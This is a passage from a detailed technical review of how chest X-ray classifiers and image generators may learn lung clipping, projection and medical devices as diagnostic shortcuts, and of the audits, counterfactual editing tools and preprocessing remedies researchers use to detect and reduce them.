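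A common setting could exaggerate the link even in a perfect model. Many diffusion models use classifier-free guidance, for which Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *RadEdit*, give this formula:

noise used = noise without prompt + w × (noise with prompt − noise without prompt)

At a guidance weight of w = 1, the model follows the prompt, and higher weights push the image further towards it. In theory, each image appears in proportion to its frequency without a prompt, multiplied by the wth power of the probability of the prompt given that image. The table applies this to the worked example, assuming that clipping is the only thing in an image that predicts disease.

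| Guidance weight | Clipped, disease prompt | Clipped, healthy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 29% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 50% | 1.5% |

Real samplers match the theory only roughly, and visible disease would also affect the result, so the theory predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. Anyone comparing prompts should still report the guidance weight.

### When a change of framing is a mistake

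Suppose a user edits a complete X-ray to add an effusion, and the edited image cuts off the left lung base. Whether the generator has made a mistake depends on what the user wanted to know.

*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) distinguishes three ways of handling the properties that a user did not ask to change. If the user asks to add an effusion, a deterministic method keeps all other properties fixed, so the lung base should stay in the frame. An undirected method changes them based on statistical associations, so it would clip more lungs if clipping and effusion tend to occur together in the data. A causal method follows a diagram of causes and effects. If severe illness causes both the effusion and the clipping, adding an effusion should not change the framing, but if the effusion itself keeps the patient in bed, the framing may change.

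A text prompt alone works much like the undirected method, because the generator has learned the correlations in its training data. Prompting this way is acceptable for producing a realistic set of effusion X-rays, but not for showing what one patient's X-ray would look like with an effusion.

### Features for devices and inverted images

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for a clipping feature without deciding in advance what it should look like. Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, applied one to Rad-DINO, an image encoder that summarises each chest X-ray as 768 numbers. Their system, SAE-Rad, converts those numbers into 49,152 features, then estimates the original numbers from the features. Training penalises errors in the estimates and activity in the features, so only about 14 features are active for a typical image.

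They trained it on 239,931 frontal images from MIMIC-CXR. One resulting feature responded most strongly to inverted radiographs, in which light and dark are reversed. Others responded to pacemakers, deep brain stimulators, orthopaedic rods and piercings. The encoder had therefore learned image processing and small objects as well as disease.

Abdulaal and colleagues illustrate only a dozen or so of the 49,152 features. None of these concerns cropping, but they are too few to infer much about the rest. The labelling method could also have hidden a clipping feature. For each feature, they gave a language model the radiologists' reports for the ten images that most activated the feature and asked what the reports had in common. Reports rarely mention framing, so if the ten images all showed clipped lungs in patients with effusions, the label would probably have been "effusion".

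Labelling features from the images would avoid this. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) gives a vision-language model the top images and their metadata. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), AI agents inspect the five X-rays on which a feature is most active, with the relevant patches highlighted. The agents look for features that detect the treatment or the imaging context instead of pneumothorax.

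All these features come from models that analyse images, not from generators. Abdulaal and colleagues did train a diffusion model to draw an X-ray from Rad-DINO's 768 numbers. When they raised the pacemaker feature and converted the result back into those numbers, the diffusion model drew a pacemaker. When they set the feature to zero, the pacemaker disappeared. They did the same with an enlarged heart. These examples show that a generator can respond to a feature in its input, but not that it has formed such a feature itself.

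### Moving through a generator's internal code

Liang, Ni and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Visualizing chest X-ray dataset biases using GANs*, trained a GAN on 164,548 frontal CheXpert images without labels, then searched for the latent codes that best reproduced real X-rays. They fitted a flat boundary between the codes of two patient groups and moved a code at right angles to it, generating images along the way.

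As a check, Liang and colleagues did this for cardiomegaly, and the heart grew. When they moved from Asian towards white patients, the whole chest changed shape and became larger, which leaves narrower margins. This resembles a change of framing, although it may reflect real differences in body size. They show sample images but report no measured rates.

Researchers could use the same method to find a clipping direction, but that direction would probably mix clipping with other features. If clipped images come mostly from sicker patients, the boundary between clipped and complete images will also partly separate AP from PA images and patients with drains from those without. Moving an image across that boundary might add a drain as well as remove a lung base.

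In *Towards disease-aware image editing of chest X-rays* (2021), researchers enlarged the heart in one healthy X-ray using Photoshop, then converted both versions into a generator's internal code. The difference between the two codes gave a direction, and moving other patients' codes along it enlarged the hearts in their X-rays too. Using a complete X-ray and a copy shifted sideways would give a cleaner direction for framing, because the two images would not differ in illness.

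Generators can learn a patient's position as a feature, at least for other kinds of scan. Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022), in *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, trained two generators on chest CT scans and searched their latent spaces for meaningful directions without using labels. They found one direction that rotated the body and another that changed breast size.

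### Disease edits that add or remove devices

The best-documented case of a generator changing an incidental property along with a disease involves tubes and drains. Han, Žigutytė and colleagues trained a diffusion model called DiffChest on 497,215 unlabelled X-rays from California, Massachusetts and Spain (*Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-Based Radiologic Image Interpretation Using Generative Pretraining*, 2023). DiffChest generates each image guided by a 512-number code. They then used 18,489 labelled PadChest images to train a simple classifier to predict diagnoses from the code. To add a disease to a healthy X-ray, they shifted its code in the direction that raised the classifier's probability for that disease and generated a new image.

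A radiologist who examined the results found that, besides disease, the edits had added drainage tubes, catheters, device wires and the wire loops that hold a breastbone together after surgery. Three radiologists then looked for the same devices in real X-rays, with 30 images for most findings. They found treatment-related confounders in about 42% of the images with pleural effusion, 17% of those with pneumothorax and 13% of those with cardiomegaly. Han and colleagues give no rates for patients without these findings, so we can't tell from these rates how strongly the devices predict disease.

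The classifier set the direction of each edit, so the tubes may reflect the classifier's shortcuts more than the generator's. But the generator had learned from unlabelled images to draw tubes, and a shift towards disease was enough to produce them. The same edited images could show whether a shift towards effusion also moves a lung out of the frame. Han and colleagues do not list cropping among the confounders they found.

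Text prompts cause similar side effects. Pérez-García and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 487,680 images from three of the four large datasets. When they used a prompt for a normal X-ray to remove a pneumothorax, the chest drain disappeared too, which they attribute to correlations in the training data. Removing signs of COVID-19 the same way altered the side markers. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* shows the reverse problem in RoentGen, where prompts for pneumothorax without chest tubes produced images with fragments of drain and no obvious pneumothorax. Both papers give examples of these errors but don't count how often they occur.

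Pérez-García and colleagues did measure one side effect that is closer to framing. They added edema to healthy X-rays, used software to outline the lungs in the edited images, and compared the result with the original outlines. The overlap (Dice score) was 95.5% before editing and 79% to 80% after edits with text alone, so the prompt had moved or reshaped the lungs. Because edema is much more common in AP images, the model may have shifted towards the look of a bedside X-ray. However, we can't tell from a Dice score which way the lungs moved or whether any part left the picture.

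Pérez-García and colleagues' remedy, RadEdit, uses two masks. One marks where the disease should change, and guidance applies only there. The other marks what must stay, such as a chest drain, and the program restores that region at every step. With both masks, the overlap for edema was 93.9%. The researchers then made 628 images that kept the drain but removed the pneumothorax. A classifier trained on a dataset where drains and pneumothorax nearly always occur together was right on 93.3% of ordinary test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones. Researchers also use later editing tools, such as *RoentMod* (2025), to look for classifier shortcuts.

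Clipping is harder to handle with masks because RadEdit assumes that the disease and the misleading cue mostly occupy different parts of the image, and a missing lung base is where an effusion would appear. Pérez-García and colleagues name the field of view as a cue that can reveal which hospital an image came from. They also centre-cropped their training images, which may have clipped some lungs.

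### The projection and effusion experiment

The most detailed measurements concern projection. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built RadCF, a generator for counterfactual edits. They trained it on CheXpert and adapted it to ChestX-ray14. Instead of a text prompt, it takes four separate inputs: projection, sex, age and whether the patient has an effusion. An edit has four steps:

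1. The model compresses a real X-ray.
2. Using the patient's actual four properties, it runs the drawing process backwards and turns the compressed image into noise.
3. The user changes one property, for example from AP to PA.
4. The model turns the same noise back into an image, using the new property.

The noise should encode everything about the patient that is not in the four inputs, so the edited image should still show the same patient's anatomy.

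Xing and colleagues used these edits to test whether effusion classifiers rely on projection. They drew ten training sets of about 5,000 to 6,000 images from ChestX-ray14, with bias levels (the intended share of effusion cases that are PA) from 0.50 to 0.95. At 0.50, 9.9% of AP images and 17.9% of PA images had an effusion, so even the mildest set was not balanced. At 0.95, the rates were 0.6% and 81.0%. Effusion is usually more common in AP images, but reversing that pattern does not affect the test of whether a classifier picks up the link.

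They trained DenseNet-121 classifiers at each level of bias, used RadCF to switch the projection of every test image, and counted how often the effusion prediction changed. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% at the lowest bias to 47% at the highest. As a control, they flipped the images, shifted them slightly or altered their colours, which doesn't change the projection. With these edits, the share stayed flat as the bias increased. The classifiers were therefore responding to projection, or to something else that RadCF changes along with it, and not just to any change in the image.

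Xing and colleagues call the rise monotonic, but there can't have been an increase at every level, because that would give a rank correlation of 1 and they report 0.94.

They also argue, less convincingly, that ordinary accuracy measures would have missed the problem, because the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. In the most biased training set, 95.5% of images with effusion were PA, compared with 3.0% of those without. On test images with the same bias, a classifier that used only projection would have an AUC of about 0.96. The reported AUCs are much lower, which suggests that the test images were less biased than the training images. If so, the falling AUC was itself a sign of the problem.

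In a second experiment, they added copies of the training images with the projection switched, so that projection predicted effusion less well. The table shows how often predictions changed when they switched the projection of the test images.

| Bias level | Effusion in AP images | Effusion in PA images | Predictions changed, original training | Predictions changed, with switched copies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
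| 0.50 | 9.9% | 17.9% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| 0.75 | 3.8% | 39.7% | 25.3% | 10.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 81.0% | 59.3% | 11.5% |

The copies removed most of the reliance on projection and barely changed the AUC on real images, which rose from 0.703 to 0.712 at the highest bias. Xing and colleagues made the copies with one version of their generator and ran the test with another, so that a classifier could not do well just by adapting to the peculiarities of one version. However, the results without the copies were rather unstable, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across five training runs at the highest bias. This may explain why this experiment gave 59% and the first gave 47%.

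### What the experiment says about generators

Xing and colleagues biased the classifiers' training data, not the generator's. They used the generator, RadCF, as a measuring tool, so comparing the ten bias levels does not show whether a generator ties projection to effusion. Other results in the same study come closer to testing this.

A linear probe predicted projection from the noise, the generator's internal code, with an AUC of 0.995 in a version of the model that had no input for projection. The AUC was still 0.967 in a version with that input, even though the noise should no longer have had to encode projection. The noise comes from running a real image backwards through the model, so it was bound to contain the information in some form, and the probe shows that this form is simple.

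Projection is also easy to change. When Xing and colleagues requested the other projection, a separate classifier detected the change in 99.6% of images. Another classifier found the original effusion status in only 73% of the edited images, compared with 81% after a change of sex and 83% after a change of age. Many of these mismatches must be the effusion classifier's own mistakes, but the extra eight to ten points after a change of projection may reflect a link between projection and effusion in either the generator or that classifier.

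In the other direction, RadCF showed almost no link. When Xing and colleagues changed effusion, the projection stayed the same in 99.7% of images. They also compared other editing methods on 1,000 test images:

| Method | Effusion changed as requested | Projection unchanged | Sex unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, text prompt only | 77.6% | 74.8% | 68.0% |
| RadEdit, with a mask | 56.6% | 99.5% | 97.2% |
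| RadEdit's generator, with separate inputs | 68.2% | 100% | 97.6% |

Xing and colleagues found that SDXL, the general-purpose generator whose crop settings the previous section described, changed the projection in a quarter of the images when given a request about effusion. This is the closest published measurement to a test of whether a disease request changes how an X-ray appears to have been taken. But it is weak evidence that SDXL learned a link between effusion and projection, because SDXL changed the patient's apparent sex even more often, and sex has little to do with effusion. SDXL may have altered the images too much overall. If it had learned the link, adding effusions would produce AP images and removing them would produce PA images. Xing and colleagues report only how often the projection stayed the same, so the direction of the changes is unknown.

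Separate inputs also let the user decide whether changing the disease should change the projection. Xing and colleagues tested this with a causal diagram in which effusion makes a bedside AP image more likely. With that diagram, changing effusion also changed the projection in 307 of 1,500 images. Without the diagram, the projection was meant to stay fixed.

Clipping could be another input of this kind. Xing and colleagues added one for medical devices when they adapted RadCF to BRAX, a Brazilian dataset, though device edits succeeded in only 73% of images, compared with 87% for projection. For MIMIC-CXR, the completeness results from CheXStruct could serve as labels. The generator could clip a complete image mostly by discarding part of the lung, but to complete a clipped image it would have to generate the missing part. Whether that part contained fluid would depend on correlations in the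 training data.

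## How can one test whether a dataset or a model contains this shortcut?

Testing a dataset can show that clipping predicts a diagnosis and that a network can detect clipping in the images, but researchers have to test a particular classifier to find out whether it relies on clipping.

### Auditing the dataset

In July 2026, Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration announced G-AUDIT, a tool for finding hidden biases in medical datasets (*New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, 2026). G-AUDIT produced the skin lesion results described earlier, which Drenkow and colleagues first posted in March 2025. It takes the images, their labels and a table of attributes, such as the patient's age or the height of the image file, and scores each attribute for utility and detectability.

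Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Drenkow and colleagues rescale the result and correct it for chance, because an attribute with many categories would otherwise score too high.

One can measure how detectable an attribute such as clipping is by training a network to predict it on some of the images and applying the network to the rest, then repeating this with different splits until every image has a prediction. The score is the mutual information between the predicted and true values. When the disease affects the image, as it does in X-rays, one trains a separate network for each disease label, because a single network might predict clipping partly by recognising effusion, which would make clipping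 seem easier to detect than it is.

Drenkow and colleagues audited skin images and 5,201 medical-record excerpts labelled for stigmatising language, but no chest X-rays. Among the skin images, the year of collection had the highest utility (0.052) and a detectability of 0.86, while age had a utility of 0.035 but a detectability of only 0.11. Among the excerpts, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of the three tasks.

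Their third dataset contains records of 34,386 intensive-care patients. Many of the attributes that were easiest to detect recorded that a measurement was missing. A missing temperature, for example, was easy to detect because the data contained a negative number in its place. If staff measure different things in different patients, a missing measurement can help predict who dies, much as a cropped lung might help predict a diagnosis.

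### Adding clipping to the audit

To audit a chest X-ray dataset for clipping, researchers would add a column that records whether each image is complete. For MIMIC-CXR, the completeness file from CXReasonBench could supply that column.

In the earlier worked example, 6% of the images were clipped, and the disease was present in 50% of those and 20% of the others. The uncertainty about the label is 0.756 bits, and knowing whether the image is clipped reduces it to 0.739. Before rescaling, the utility is about 0.018 bits, or 2.4% of the total uncertainty. Mutual information averages over all images, so a rare attribute gets a low score even if it is strong evidence where it occurs. An auditor should also report the likelihood ratio, which was 3.6 in this example.

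Errors in the new column would lower the score further. If a detector produced nearly as many false alarms as correct detections, as calculated earlier for Bodritti's detector at this prevalence, the measured utility would fall to about 0.010 bits.

The standard procedure would need some changes to test for clipping. Drenkow and colleagues randomly flipped their skin images during training, which would prevent a network from learning which lung is missing. They also shrank the images to 224 × 224 pixels. At that size, a missing centimetre of lung base in a 40 cm wide X-ray is less than 6 pixels high, so the audit should use the same image size as the classifier. Because G-AUDIT scores each attribute separately, part of clipping's utility may come from its link with AP projection. Running the audit separately on AP and PA images would show whether clipping adds anything beyond projection.

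Drenkow and colleagues also estimate how much harm an attribute could do. They add an artificial mark that a network can always detect, train models with the mark linked to the label at different strengths, then test them on images where the mark always appears with the wrong label. For the skin attributes with the highest utility, the estimated worst-case drop in AUC was about 0.2.

That estimate would probably be far too pessimistic for clipping. In the worked example, clipping every healthy patient's image and no diseased patient's would lower the AUC from 0.86 to 0.64, also a drop of about 0.2, but no hospital has data like that. When clipping was unrelated to disease at the second hospital, the AUC fell by 0.013.

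### Comparing groups of patients

A dataset audit can't show what a model will do with an attribute. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* quotes Mathias Unberath, one of the G-AUDIT researchers, as saying "we have zero control over what the model uses to make the prediction".

The simplest way to test a model is to compare its performance on patients with and without the suspected cue. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) did this for chest drains, which doctors use to treat pneumothorax. Two data science students labelled drains in CheXpert images. The researchers then tested pneumothorax classifiers trained on up to 24,000 other CheXpert images. The negative cases were always 300 images without pneumothorax or drains. With the largest training set, the AUC was 0.85 when all the pneumothorax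 patients had drains and 0.77 when none did. On ChestX-ray14 images, the figures were 0.81 and 0.66.

The same comparison could reveal a clipping shortcut. In the worked example, the AUC is 0.85 when all the images are complete and 0.96 when only the diseased images are clipped. Testing only clipped images would hide this difference.

But the two groups may differ in other ways. Patients with drains may have a larger or more obvious pneumothorax, and patients with clipped images may be sicker. Comparing two versions of the same patient's image avoids this problem.

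### A paired crop test

Pavlak and colleagues used such comparisons to check the earlier version of the audit method. They inserted artificial marks into medical images, varied how strongly the marks were linked to the label, and tested hundreds of trained models against true counterfactuals. Cropping is just as easy to control, since any image program can remove a lung without a generator. A test could work like this:

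1. Select complete frontal images from healthy patients and from patients with disease in only one lung, with a radiologist's record of which lung is affected.
2. Make three copies of each image: one without the left lung, one without the right lung, and one without an equal area elsewhere, such as the empty margins, neck or abdomen.
3. Resize the copies as the classifier requires and record how much each crop changes the predicted log-odds of disease.
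4. Compare the changes between healthy patients, patients whose diseased lung was removed, and patients whose diseased lung is still visible.

The control crop matters because cutting off any part of the image enlarges what remains. Few X-rays have enough margin for a control crop as large as a whole lung, so the test may have to remove only the outer third of a lung. Widely framed images would be best, and von Berg and colleagues' results suggest there are many.

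Losing information also changes the scores. In the earlier example of patients with an effusion on one side or none, removing the left lung from the image raised the correct score for healthy patients from near zero to 11%. The table compares the correct scores with those the classifier would give if it also multiplied the odds of disease by four for a missing lung.

| Patient | Complete image | Left lung removed, no shortcut | Left lung removed, with shortcut |
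|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Near 0% | 11% | 33% |
| Effusion on the left | Near 100% | 11% | 33% |
| Effusion on the right | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |

For the first two groups, lost information alone explains a score of 11%, so a higher score suggests a shortcut. Removing an equal area of empty margin should barely change any of the scores. If it also raises them, the classifier is probably responding to tight framing or enlargement rather than the missing lung.

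Patients with disease in the lung that remains after cropping are useful test cases when the classifier is less certain. Suppose it gives a faint effusion on the right a probability of 60%. Cropping out the healthy left lung leaves the fluid in view, so the score should change little. If the classifier had learned the shortcut, the score would rise to 86%.

With real patients, nobody knows in advance what score a cropped image should get. One way to estimate it is to train a second classifier on images that a program has cropped at random, regardless of diagnosis. This classifier would learn to use the visible lung to predict disease in the hidden one, but cropping itself would not predict disease in its training data. If the original classifier gives the same cropped images higher scores than the second one does, it may be using a shortcut.

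The classifier may also be reacting unpredictably to images unlike those it was trained on. To check, researchers could train several versions of it on data in which clipping and disease are associated to different degrees. If the excess grows with the association, as the effect of projection did in Xing and colleagues' experiment, the classifier has probably learned a shortcut. If the excess stays the same, unfamiliarity is a more likely explanation.

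### RoentMod

Cropping can remove evidence of disease, but adding disease to test how a classifier responds requires an image editor. *RoentMod*, posted in September 2025, describes an editor built from two existing models without further training. The editor uses Stable Diffusion's program for altering images, with most of the network weights taken from RoentGen. The program compresses a real X-ray, adds noise, and removes the noise while following a prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". Adding more noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the patient's anatomy.

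In the first version of *RoentMod*, two readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For six of the eight findings tested, the requested disease appeared in 89% to 99% of images. The paper acknowledged that these results might be too favourable because the readers had seen no real images for comparison. The journal version, published in March 2026, added a study that mixed real and edited images, and readers judged 97% of the edited images realistic.

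RoentMod then added one disease at a time to MIMIC-CXR images with no findings and ran four existing classifiers on the edited images. In every classifier, adding a disease also changed the predictions for the other diseases. Ark+, the least affected, still ranked patients 20 to 58 percentiles higher for other findings after RoentMod added a lung mass. ElixrB's predictions of pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75 percentiles. These large shifts in rank may reflect only small changes in probability. If most patients have probabilities close to zero, a small increase can move one patient past many others.

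The team also trained a new classifier on real ChestX-ray14 images and their edited versions. The table compares its AUCs with those of TorchXRayVision, a public model trained only on real images from the same dataset.

| Finding | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.907 → 0.950 | 0.734 → 0.798 | 0.890 → 0.907 |
| Edema | 0.766 → 0.901 | 0.702 → 0.762 | 0.762 → 0.796 |
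| Pleural effusion | 0.862 → 0.909 | 0.822 → 0.851 | 0.832 → 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 → 0.746 | 0.525 → 0.549 | 0.664 → 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 → 0.922 | No labels | 0.784 → 0.898 |
| Mass | 0.810 → 0.854 | 0.565 → 0.578 | 0.841 → 0.833 |

The new classifier responded much less to unrelated diseases, and its AUC improved for every finding except mass in PadChest. But the public model was not an exact control, so other differences in training may explain some of the gains. Because each edited image contained only one added disease, the new classifier also learned to underestimate other diseases when one disease was present.

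None of this tested clipping, but RoentMod is a useful example of what can go wrong when an audit includes a generator.

### When the generator has the same bias

RoentMod often added an unrequested enlarged heart. It did so in 92% of edits for edema, which makes medical sense because heart failure often causes edema, but also in 35% to 50% of edits for each of the other diseases. If a classifier predicts cardiomegaly after RoentMod adds a lung mass, it may be detecting an enlarged heart that the edit also added.

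A generator could confound a test for clipping in the same way. If it has learned that effusions go with tight framing, it may also cut off a lung base when asked to add an effusion. The researchers would then attribute the whole change in the classifier's score to the fluid. This risk is greatest when the generator and classifier learned from the same dataset, because both may have picked up the same correlation. If the generator has never learned to clip, testing with its images would miss the shortcut.

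Researchers can reduce this risk by measuring the lungs before and after each edit and excluding pairs in which the frame moved. The RoentMod team found that brightness changed only in the expected region for each disease, which suggests that most edits did not change the framing. As a further control, researchers can edit the same X-ray with a prompt for a normal chest. Any change in the classifier's score would then come from traces left by the editing process, including ones too subtle for a radiologist to see.

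Ordinary cropping is safer than a generator for testing the effect of removing a lung from an image. You need a generator only for the opposite test, which fills in the missing part of a clipped image.

### What heatmaps miss

A saliency map can reveal that a classifier relies on a text marker, but it can't highlight the part of a lung that lies outside the image. The map may instead highlight the cut edge of the ribs, the heart or the remaining lung, and a reviewer could mistake this for sound medical reasoning. Methods that hide parts of the image have the same limitation, because they can't restore the missing part.

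Saliency maps can be misleading even when the cue is visible. The journal version of *RoentMod* cites studies in which some maps stayed nearly identical after researchers replaced a model's weights with random ones. Such maps may show little more than the edges in an image. Comparing maps from before and after cropping would be more informative than looking at a single map, but the change in the model's prediction is more direct evidence.

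*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes cues with a clear location, such as rulers, from those without one, such as a slight colour shift caused by a scanner. The missing part of a cropped lung has a location, but it is outside the image.

Researchers can use a model's internal activity to find more examples of a known cue, without relying on a heatmap. They start with a few images that have the cue and a few that do not, and find the direction in the model's activity that separates the two groups. They then score every other image by how far its activity lies in that direction. People check the highest-scoring images, correct the labels and repeat the process. This could find more clipped images even though the missing lung has no pixels for a heatmap to highlight. But a direction learned from clipped and complete images might also reflect projection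 or disease severity, so both groups should contain similar patients.

### Attention heads that look at corners

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched a model's individual components for a shortcut. A vision transformer divides an image into small patches, 196 in this case, and its attention heads determine how much information to take from each patch. The researchers examined all 144 heads of one model and found one that often focused on the top-left corner, where X-rays may have text. They counted an image as affected if this head gave the corner patches, on average, more than twice as much attention as the central patches.

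By this measure, 62% of 200 COVID-19 images and 79% of 200 ChestX-ray14 images were affected. But the model was trained on ordinary photographs, so the 79% shows that a general-purpose network tends to focus on corner markings, not that a chest X-ray classifier has learned to use them for diagnosis.

To check that the text caused this, Muhumuza and Kalenzi erased the corner of each COVID-19 image. When they filled it with flat grey, the head's attention to it increased further, probably because the patch stood out. When they filled it with texture from its surroundings, attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. The paired crop test should also avoid adding a conspicuous object, so it is better to cut the image and resize it than to paint over a lung in black or grey.

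Muhumuza and Kalenzi then disabled the head in a classifier fine-tuned on CheXpert. This changed the diagnosis for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. Disabling two more heads changed it for 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that the model stores the information about the text in several places, and that tests of its output therefore cannot detect the shortcut. But one would expect the same results if the classifier did not use the text at all. Erasing the text and checking whether the diagnoses changed would have been a better test, but they report only how erasing it affected attention.

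### An automated search for shortcuts

All these tests require someone to suspect a particular cue. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* describes an attempt to remove this requirement with a sparse autoencoder and an AI agent. The researchers trained a pneumothorax classifier on 1,152 CheXpert images, half with both a pneumothorax and a drain and half with neither, so a drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The classifier used the internal features of Rad-DINO, the image encoder described in the previous section.

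The autoencoder split those features into 12,288 simpler ones. The researchers kept the 120 that best separated images with and without pneumothorax, and asked the agent to rate each from 0 to 10 for how likely it was to be a misleading cue. The agent rated 38 of them 8 or higher. Its descriptions included drains, heart-monitor leads, text at the top border and the edge of a black strip at the bottom of the image. The strip is the closest of these to a framing cue, because programs often add black padding to images that are not square. None of the published examples describes a missing lung.

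The classifier had learned the drain shortcut. In the worst of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain, it classified only 33.3% of test images correctly, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers also used the agent's features to train a classifier that relied less on these cues, and several versions of it matched or exceeded the balanced classifier's accuracy. However, each combination had only 25 test patients, so one patient accounts for four percentage points.

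The search could easily overlook clipping. A clipping feature would be active in only a few percent of images, so it might not be among the 120 that best separate the diagnoses. The agent also judges a feature from highlighted patches, which cannot include a lung outside the picture. If the highlights fell on the heart beside the cut edge, the agent might describe the feature as evidence of an enlarged heart. Showing the agent a patient's image before and after cropping would make the difference easier to recognise.

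## What reduces the problem, and at what cost?

A brief search found no study that tested a remedy against clipping. The evidence comes from studies of related cues, such as text markers and the patient's race. The table compares five remedies for classifiers, none of which restores the part of the lung missing from the image.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding clipped images | The cue, but only from the training data | Clipped images at the hospital that uses the classifier |
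| Balancing clipping across diagnoses | The link between clipping and diagnosis | Labels for disease outside the frame |
| Cropping every image to the lungs | Margins and most text markers | The gap where a lung should be |
| Masking everything outside the lungs | Nearly all the surroundings | The shape of the lungs, including a cut edge |
| Random cropping during training | Most of the link, if the artificial crops look like real ones | Labels for disease that a crop has cut off |

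### Excluding clipped images

Excluding clipped images is the simplest remedy, but it removes a larger share of diseased images than of healthy ones. In the earlier worked example, 600 of 10,000 images are clipped and half of those show disease, so exclusion removes 6% of all images, 3.8% of the healthy ones and 13.8% of the diseased ones. If the sickest patients are the hardest to position, the lost cases are also the most severe. A test set filtered the same way would then make the classifier look better than it is, because it would contain fewer of the patients who are hardest to image.

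The filter itself may add to the imbalance. Dropping every image that CheXStruct failed or filtered out beforehand would remove 46% of the frontal images in MIMIC-CXR. *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* warns that lung segmentation may fail more often in pneumonia because the borders of the lungs are blurred. Replacing the paper's lung masks with plain rectangles gave similar results on one dataset, which suggests that the shape of the masks was not biasing its analysis. But this result doesn't show whether a filter based on mask quality would discard more patients with pneumonia.

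Excluding clipped images from training also means the classifier is not trained on a kind of image that the hospital using it will still produce. The hospital must then either reject those images or accept the classifier's predictions despite that gap in its training.

### Balancing clipping across diagnoses

Balancing keeps clipped images in training but stops clipping from predicting the diagnosis. In the worked example, discarding 225 of the 300 clipped images with disease would lower the disease rate among clipped images from 50% to 20%, the same as among the others, but would lose about a tenth of all diseased images. Weighting avoids this loss. If each clipped image with disease counts as 0.4 of an image and each clipped healthy one as 1.6, the weighted totals are 120 diseased and 480 healthy, which also gives a rate of 20%.

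Balancing would also make the classifier in the worked example less accurate at a hospital where the link holds, lowering its AUC by 0.007.

Real datasets are harder to balance because they have a dozen or more diagnoses, and clipping may be more common in some than in others. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) lists the drawbacks of several balancing methods for demographic groups. Shrinking the larger groups wastes data, and training a separate model for each group leaves the smallest with too few examples. A model trained only on the 600 clipped images would have that second problem. Developers can instead add edited images, as Xing and colleagues did for projection and the *RoentMod* team did for disease. But balancing doesn't change the labels, so an image is still labeled as having an effusion even if the effusion is outside the frame.

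### Cropping to the lungs, or masking the rest

Software that crops to the lungs draws a box around whatever lung it finds. Suppose a patient's two lungs together measure 28 cm in both width and height, and the right lung is 12 cm wide. In a complete image, the right lung takes up 43% of the box's width. If the left lung is missing, the right one fills the box, and resizing that box to a square makes the lung 2.3 times as wide as it should be for its height. Preserving the proportions avoids the stretching but requires padding, which would then distinguish most one-lung images from complete ones.

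Cropping every image to a tight box around the lungs makes them touch all four edges, so a missing margin no longer distinguishes clipped images. A straight-cut lung border or an absent costophrenic angle still identifies them. If developers leave a safety margin around the box, clipped images can again be recognized by their missing margin, because the original image has nothing beyond the lung on the clipped side.

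The best recent comparison of cropping and masking concerns race, which neural networks can recognise from chest X-rays but radiologists cannot. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained diagnostic classifiers on MIMIC-CXR with four kinds of preprocessing: none, lung masking, lung cropping, and CLAHE, which adjusts contrast within small tiles of the image. The masks kept a margin around the lungs. To measure how much information about race each classifier retained, they froze it and trained an extra layer to predict race from its internal features. They tested on held-out MIMIC-CXR images and on 51,627 images from CheXpert.

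| Preprocessing | Race AUC, Boston | Race AUC, CheXpert | Diagnostic AUC, Boston | Diagnostic AUC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

On CheXpert, cropping removed about a quarter of the race prediction's advantage over chance and barely lowered diagnostic performance. Masking removed nearly half of that advantage but lowered the diagnostic AUC by 0.046. CLAHE made no real difference to race prediction or diagnosis.

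Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can reduce racial encoding without a loss of accuracy. This is less certain because cropping did not reduce race prediction in Boston. The extra layer probably learned race from Boston images, in which case the drop in race prediction on CheXpert may only mean that what it had learned transferred less well. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups is a closer measure of harm than race prediction. Cropping narrowed this difference from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert but widened it from 0.033 to 0.035 in Boston.

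Sutariya and Petersen's study offers little information about clipped images and may have excluded many of them. They kept only images whose lung masks had an estimated overlap score above 0.7. This filter may be why their training, validation and test sets together contain 3,527 fewer images than the 41,168 they had selected.

### What a mask takes away

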